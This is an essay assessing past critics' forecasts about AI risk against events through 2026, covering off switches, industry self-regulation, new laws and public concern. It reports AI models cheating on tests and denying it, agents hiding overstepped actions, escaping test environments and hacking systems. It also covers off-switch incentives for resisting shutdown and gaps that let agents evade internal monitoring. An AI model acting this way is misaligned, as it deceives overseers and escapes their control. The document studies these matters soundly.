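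The AI Security Institute found the same combination in July, when it tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Detection is also imperfect. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to look for cheating in older test records and had people confirm each case it reported, but warned that the tool could have missed others.

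The most important question for the pessimists is whether small cheats lead to larger ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning made at Gray Swan's launch that they do. Some experimental evidence supports this. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as InternetUA noted.

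The critics were right that clever systems would understand us, but wrong to conclude that this understanding would make the systems safe. Cegłowski's point about complex motives is undecided. Models do have many tendencies that nobody chose, but a system with messy motives can do harm, just as one with simple motives can.

### The off switch

In a reply to Musk and Hawking quoted by Scientific American, Schmidt asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He also asked whether they wouldn't then turn the computers off. The roboticist Alan Winfield similarly argued that we would have a problem if we built a human-level AI, if it understood itself, if it made itself superintelligent, if it started to consume resources, and if we then failed to pull the plug. Pinker expected engineers to add safeguards as they went, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage", and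 compared this to the common sense that goes into table saws and food processors.

Michael Shermer, who collected these arguments in 2017, also cited DeepMind's work on a "big red button", but that research doesn't quite support him. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) because a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions that cost it reward. They showed that some learning methods don't have this problem and that another could be adapted to remove it.

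In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley concluded that a machine would want people to keep its off switch only if it was unsure what they wanted. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the plan is worth 2 on average. If it first lets the owner stop it, and the owner always knows which case is real, the average is 6, because the owner blocks the plan when it is bad.

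The advantage of waiting for the owner's decision shrinks as the machine becomes more confident in its plan. Suppose the owner misjudges one plan in ten. If the machine is 60% confident, waiting has an expected value of 5, compared with 2 for acting without the owner. At 95% confidence, waiting is worse, at 8.5 compared with 9. A confident machine with a fallible owner would therefore have an incentive to do without the switch, even if its only goal were to do what the owner wants. Developers don't build today's models this way, so the result can guide design but doesn't describe existing systems.

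In practice, people have noticed a good deal of misbehavior by AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and tried to hide what it was doing, but someone found out. In its headline on the Hugging Face breach, TechCrunch called OpenAI's hacker noisy and fast "but not unstoppable". No AI system is known to have prevented its developers from shutting it down for good.

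The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed, though, and monitoring has had gaps. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The testers found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all, but it now does so for its most capable models. In a separate review that month, METR's best guess was that misalignment at Anthropic posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

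Switching off an AI system is also less simple than it was in 2015. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off, though every customer who relies on the model then loses access. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and nobody can switch off all the copies. According to InternetUA, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's tests, so some of the models that most need an off switch are ones that nobody can fully shut down.

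Schmidt's claim has held for the systems built so far, but it is undecided for more capable ones because it also depends on people noticing a problem in time. Pinker's version relied on progress in AI being "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave plenty of time for feedback. That premise has failed. Etzioni was more careful than either. In 2017 he called for an "impregnable" off switch, which suggests he thought something might attack it.

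### Pinker in 2026

Pinker restated his case this autumn, after Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate in September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on the grounds that debates are a spectator sport, but repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander (2026) replied in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his argument needed only the observation that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, and that one will eventually exceed us. He also collected Pinker's earlier doubts. In 2023, for example, Pinker had pointed to a chatbot's simple error and doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

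Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out in November. It opens with a scenario that Alexander helped write for the AI Futures Project in 2025, in which an AI pretends to be safe, brings prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker noted that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had called the most likely year when they published the scenario, was about six weeks away. He admitted that their median dates were somewhat later. He also noted that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

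Pinker and Alexander disagree less than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical reply written in Rand's voice, notes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it outright. In Robbins's summary, Pinker sees intelligence as a mechanism for solving particular problems and calls Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points". He also argues that AI's dependence on chips and electricity supplied by people protects against an apocalypse. Alexander replies that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, because it generalises wrongly or finds shortcuts to its rewards, and that people will hand over the power themselves.

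The 2026 evidence favours Alexander on unintended goals. Gray Swan measures shortcuts to reward, and their rates are well above zero. Pinker has the stronger argument for now on whether machines depend on people, because robots can't yet replace the workers who run the power stations. But that protection would end if people handed the job over to machines, as Alexander expects.

Pinker has changed his position more than he acknowledges. In 2015 he called the fear of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and thought safeguards would follow from common sense. According to the subtitle of his 2026 letter, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive", and Robbins reports that Pinker's November essay lists safeguards, including liability. His position is now about how much to worry and what to do, and no longer depends on machines being harmless by nature.

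## Did companies regulate themselves?

Pinker now wants safeguards such as liability, which someone has to impose. In 2016 the largest technology companies offered to set standards for AI themselves. Most of the critics opposed new laws, but most said only that it was too early for governments to regulate AI. Few promised that companies would regulate themselves.

### What people claimed in 2016 and 2017

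On 1 September 2016, The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reported, citing anonymous sources, that researchers from Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had been meeting to agree on ethical standards. People in the industry worried that regulators would step in, so they were planning a "self-policing organization", but they hadn't worked out how it would function. *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, objected that the public couldn't see how these insiders defined harm or whose harm they counted.

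Four weeks later the companies launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with company representatives in half of its ten board seats. By then they were proposing a milder role than policing. The partnership would do research and recommend best practices but would not lobby governments, according to Parloff (2016) in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*. LeCun joined the board for Facebook, and the founders were in talks with Etzioni's institute. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind promised "new models of open collaboration and accountability" in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016).

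The Partnership on AI has done much of what it set out to do. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a forum where companies meet academics and campaigners, and in 2020 the Partnership launched a public database of AI incidents. But it had no power to punish members. The digital rights group Access Now resigned that October, saying it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed its member companies' behavior.

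Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the boldest claim for the industry. In a submission to the White House, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he wrote that the private sector was "ahead of the curve" on the more serious questions about general AI. His example was OpenAI, then a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That example has not held up, because OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and now sells subscriptions to its agents. Schmidt and Thrun's claim that companies were already doing rigorous safety research has held up better. The companies did publish such research, but publishing it does not commit them to act on the results.

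*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, drew on 161 public comments and reported a general consensus that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". Commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those for vehicle safety. The council also concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government's near-term policies should be almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. The Hill's *White House* reported that large technology companies had lobbied for light rules before the report came out, so the consensus partly reflected the industry's wishes.

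In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Obama*, Barack Obama said he wanted a "relatively light touch" while the technology was young and more government involvement as it matured. The Stanford panel behind the One Hundred Year Study thought attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided because nobody had a clear definition of it. Peter Stone, a panel member, told The New York Times that the panel was not arguing that there should be no regulation. He also said it had deliberately given no credence to the singularity.

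### Brooks's question and Etzioni's rules

In July 2017 Musk told US state governors that governments should regulate AI before anything went wrong, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. Two days later Brooks and robotics executives from Amazon and Toyota dismissed the idea at an event at MIT. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks suggested talking instead about regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas. In an interview with TechCrunch that week, he asked which behaviour Musk wanted a rule to change, and said that a rule that applied to nothing was pointless.

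Brooks was right about the Teslas. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the US road safety regulator found that their driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. His question to Musk was also reasonable in 2017, when there was no general AI system to regulate. California's current law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than anyone had used by then.

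In The Community Voice, Etzioni argued for regulating what AI systems do, such as how safely a car drives, instead of trying to define and restrain the whole field. He also wanted to amend the common law so that "My A.I. did it" could not excuse illegal behaviour. An article in Communications of the ACM later proposed nearly the same rules.

Lawmakers have since adopted parts of his programme. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A 2019 California law requires bots to identify themselves when they try to sell something or influence a vote, and the EU's AI Act now requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. His rule against keeping confidential information without its source's approval has not become a general law.

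It is harder to say when regulation stopped being premature, but the 2016 White House report provides a standard. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, researchers at the report's workshops named signs that general AI might be approaching. One was a single method that could do work that had previously required several. Another was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. Language models showed both by about 2023. The researchers also expected systems to handle broader and less structured tasks. The report's example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person, which nobody has built, though software agents now take on other broad tasks.

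By most of these signs, "at this time" ended around 2023, so the claim that regulation was premature held for roughly seven years. Those who made it were wrong mainly about how much time they had. Obama had imagined that people would see general AI coming over three or five decades and would have time to work out a response.

### Google's promises

In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google published principles for its AI work, which it described as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment, and that it might adapt its approach as it learned.

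The following spring Google set up an outside ethics council and abolished it after little more than a week. Nearly 2,500 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on immigrants and transgender people. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needs the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year would change anything. The philosopher Evan Selinger said the principles were too flexible to require any real sacrifice from Google and had no well-defined means of enforcement. The writer Adam Greenfield couldn't imagine any panel's advice overriding the market or a perceived need to compete.

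Greenfield's forecast was accurate. In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together (Fortune, 2025). In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused the company of breaking its promise.

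In May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). At least two researchers left Google DeepMind. Alex Turner had campaigned against the deal inside the company, and describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how Hassabis insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed". Sofia Liguori left over existing military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Google.

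Turner and Liguori opposed the contracts, so they are not neutral witnesses. Supplying AI for classified networks also isn't the same as building a weapon. People who relied on Google's 2018 pledge had no way to hold the company to it, though a defender could say that Google changed its policy openly, as it had said it might.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models with outside help before release, protect model weights from theft, and publish reports on what each new model could do and where it was unsafe. Nine more companies joined later.

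*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on whether their public conduct matched their promises. The average was 52%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero. The scores are based on disclosure, the only way outsiders can check a voluntary promise, so a company might protect its weights well and still score poorly because it said nothing about it.

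Some of the companies' lapses were obvious. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. That summer, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments.

Governments obtained a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. The leading American developers mostly met the deadline, though xAI had published only a draft. Several signatories had published nothing.

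Publishing a framework was easier than keeping the rest of the promise. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), a panel of experts graded seven companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but the companies' own staff have since made similar admissions.

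### Safety frameworks, weaker and stronger

A safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them. It also lists the safeguards a model needs once it has each ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

Companies have sometimes applied their own safety rules at a cost to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might resist their operators' attempts to change them or shut them down, a possibility many critics had dismissed.

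Companies have also loosened their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise because its leaders thought stopping would not help anyone while rivals carried on. The new policy replaced the promise with regular public reports on risk and narrower conditions for a delay.

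Both companies argued that if only the most careful company stops, the less careful ones end up in the lead. That argument has some force, but every company could have made it from the start, so a promise to stop that depends on rivals stopping was always weak.

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in September 2026, when the company began to release GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI tightened its internal security when it saw early evidence of the model's abilities. In its original 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The new rating is not directly comparable, because it covers what the model can do before safeguards. OpenAI now largely judges for itself whether the safeguards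 are good enough.

### The law arrives

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious attempt at a law for the most powerful models. It would have required developers to have safety plans and to be able to shut a model down completely, much as Etzioni had wanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments. Ng and LeCun campaigned against it. Ng argued, as Etzioni had in 2017, that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

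Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, and other states followed. The table summarises *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026), *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

| Law | Starts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Lets the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers |
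| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are a concrete answer to Brooks, since they require companies to disclose their safety plans and report accidents. Under California's law, critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In 2016 the US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology.

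The state laws depend mostly on publicity, and their fines are much smaller than the EU's. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but New York's maximum would equal about ten minutes of its sales.

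The most forceful intervention so far came through export controls rather than any of these laws. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

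This partly fits the advice of 2016, because officials adapted powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission did the same when it used its authority over unfair and deceptive practices to subpoena both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). But the commenters of 2016 wanted familiar rules so that companies would know what to expect. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so Brooks's question now applies to the government, and outsiders can't tell what a company must do to avoid another withdrawal.

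European enforcement is only beginning. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, in which case the Act would not apply to these incidents.

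### What voluntary measures achieved

The laws borrowed heavily from the companies' own practices. California, New York and Illinois all require a published safety framework. Companies had invented these frameworks and tried them out for more than two years before any state required one. Legislators would have had much less to copy if they had written the rules in 2017. This is the best argument for having waited, and it supports the critics who said regulation was premature.

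Companies still write much of the content of the rules they must follow. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, but it may change the framework if it explains why. A company could therefore still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it did so publicly.

Some companies have also let in outside reviewers when the law didn't require it. For the three-week test of its agent monitoring, OpenAI gave deep access to one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. It then let METR publish an unflattering account of the gaps in that monitoring, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

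METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but found the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did, so without METR's access, readers would have had too favourable an impression. But Anthropic granted that access voluntarily, and companies that refuse it face no comparable scrutiny until Illinois requires audits in 2028.

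Companies have also paused or delayed some of their work. According to Kahn, OpenAI stopped some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research to improve capabilities.

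The pause is evidence for the critics who trusted companies. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost that no law required, nine months after dropping its promise to stop. On METR's current trend, the length of task that rivals' models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. But the benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

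Companies have been less forthcoming about their failures. Kahn also reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. California's reporting rule probably would not have required a report, because it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and sharply increased risks of catastrophe.

### Asking for rules and lobbying over them

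Some people inside the companies now argue that voluntary measures are not enough. In a September 2026 essay described by Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling safely at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make the companies' frameworks mandatory, with auditors, public agencies and international bodies to enforce them. Hagemann took nearly the opposite position in 2016, using OpenAI as his example of why the industry could be trusted.

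Pachocki still argued for training much smarter models quickly, saying people will need them for defence. Kahn called this argument circular. A company that accepts Pachocki's argument might sincerely want binding rules and still not slow down much without them.

We can't tell from a company's calls for regulation which rules it will accept. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

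Other companies and investors have spent money to prevent strict state laws. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposed such laws and had more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026. The Partnership on AI's founders had said that the organisation would not lobby, but that commitment never applied to its members.

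Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three main proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, a provision close to Etzioni's first rule. Most of the act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task AI models can complete would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

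## Did concern about AI risk fade, and did it crowd out present harms?

The bills now before Congress exist because concern about advanced AI lasted. Some critics expected it to pass, as fears of earlier technologies had. Others complained that talk of distant dangers took attention away from the harm AI was already doing to workers, defendants and patients. These criticisms conflict somewhat, because the first group counted fear for jobs as part of the panic, while the second thought it was the fear worth having.

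### The panic cycle

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center made the clearest forecast that fear of AI would fade. He borrowed his model from *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) by ITIF, the think tank behind the Luddite Award. It described how privacy advocates make exaggerated claims about a new technology, journalists repeat them, and a frenzy follows until calmer views prevail. The cycle has four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on.

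In *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (April 2017), Hagemann put AI in the second stage and wrote that the frenzy "will inevitably pass", though he thought the peak was still to come. By July, Musk had asked state governors to regulate AI, and Hagemann thought the peak had arrived, writing in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* that "we're probably on the cusp of a period of deflating dread". He expected AI to become as ordinary as the car and the internet.

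"Inevitably" sets no date, so that forecast is untestable. "On the cusp" does set one, at least roughly.

### What researchers thought at the time

Concern about AI risk might well have faded if experts had not shared it. In 2015 Popular Science told readers that AI researchers were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with a list of researchers who were worried, or at least expected something drastic. He included only full professors with highly cited work and respected industry scientists, who had each made several strong statements on the record. He found ten living researchers and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Stuart Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never voiced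 concern in public were privately taking the problem seriously.

Not everyone on the list was alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace people and welcomed it. David McAllester thought the singularity would be incredibly dangerous but expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, which would leave time to experiment. A hand-picked list can't show how common a view is, but this one does show that Popular Science was wrong to speak for the whole field.

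The 2016 survey by AI Impacts measured opinion much better. It asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to five outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Two thirds thought the problem Russell described, of machines with the wrong objective, was at least moderately important. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, while 11% wanted a lower one.

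Seventy-four of the same researchers described a misunderstanding behind people's fears. Of these, 13 said that people underestimated how far away general AI was, and 11 objected to the idea that AI would control us or come into conflict with us. So a typical researcher in 2016 could think the public misunderstood AI and still see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers again in October 2023, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The share who wanted safety research to get more priority had risen to about 70%. The 5% median may partly reflect how badly people handle small probabilities, as AI Impacts conceded in 2016, but researchers' concern had clearly not faded.

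### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, became far more worried in 2023. In 2015 Hinton told The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", though he was already pessimistic about how governments would use it. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely, and told The New York Times that he no longer thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it, which brains can't do.

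That July, Bengio told a US Senate hearing that human-level AI might be only years away. He and others had once thought it was decades or even centuries away. Both men now thought it could come sooner, which made an old worry urgent.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun and Ng did not. Popular Science had claimed in 2015 that the people who built AI were not worried about it, and after the statement nobody could say that. The signatures don't prove that the risk is real, though, and the company heads had interests of their own.

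### Politics since 2023

Governments lost interest for a while. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice-President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the same month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. These events seemed to fit the idea of a panic cycle, in which fears eventually fade. But in October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

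Alarm spread quickly in 2026. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) reported that an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company, drew more than 60 million views in two days in February. Shumer described AI that creates new AI and predicted a disruption much bigger than COVID-19.

In September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban has become law.

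Trump seems to have come to accept that the risk is real, but not to support doing much about it. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

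Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

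### The public

Hagemann started from a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 American adults, taken in spring 2017, in which 73% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans and 65% of independents supported US regulation of AI. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The questions differ, so the polls can't show how much support has grown, but they give no sign that it has gone away.

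Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, so its results are easier to compare. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew reported that 50% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT made AI familiar. Under the panic cycle, concern should have fallen, because people are supposed to lose their fear of a tool as they get used to it. The answers cover all kinds of worry, including jobs and privacy, and probably few respondents had extinction in mind. Hagemann's forecast was equally broad, so the poll is a fair test of it.

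### A cycle that keeps restarting

Hagemann's forecast that fear of AI was about to fade has failed. He could point to the quieter years between 2018 and 2022, but the fear then came back stronger, which his model doesn't allow for.

Others have dated the peak of the panic later. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023) announced a report from the think tank's Center for Data Innovation that used the same four stages and put AI fear near the top of the second, six years after Hagemann had put it there. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. In *Don’t Panic* (July 2026), Sean Higgins of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the argument to jobs, writing that history shows such fears "are usually misplaced" and citing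 farming, which shed most of its workers without causing mass unemployment.

The theory cannot be disproved if its defenders treat chatbots as a new technology with its own cycle, because they could explain any rise in fear the same way. ITIF's choice of cases also favours the theory, since it studied the printing press, the phonograph and film, where the worst fears look foolish today. A study of asbestos, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons would have found a different pattern. Hagemann's example of the car also fits his argument poorly, because cars became indispensable but still kill more than a million people a year, and would kill more without safety rules.

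In 2023, ITIF drew on the cycle to advise lawmakers to hold off on rules aimed at generative AI until the final stage, when everyone can see that the fears were wrong. The worse problem with this advice is that if the fears were right, that stage would never come, and lawmakers who followed it would never adopt the rules.

### The boom that was supposed to bust

Robin Hanson's forecast was about how much money deep learning would make. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a December 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared an invention that makes every kind of pipe cheaper with one that improves only the very largest pipes. The second makes for better demonstrations, but it earns less overall because most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He thought deep learning was like the second invention, because it did best with huge amounts of data and needed expensive experts. He had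 tweeted that most firms "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data".

Robin Hanson concluded that the technology could not "remake the world economy in two decades", and that to the extent that the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust". In the post, he did not discuss whether people would stop worrying about AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the boom looked no different from earlier ones and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

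The bust Hanson predicted has not come. He had named the signs that would prove him wrong, including huge new revenue streams and soaring share prices. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026. Shane Legg's forecast was closer. In an interview that Alexander quoted, Legg expected a boom around 2020 and then a decade of rapid progress. But he also expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s, which was too early by most definitions.

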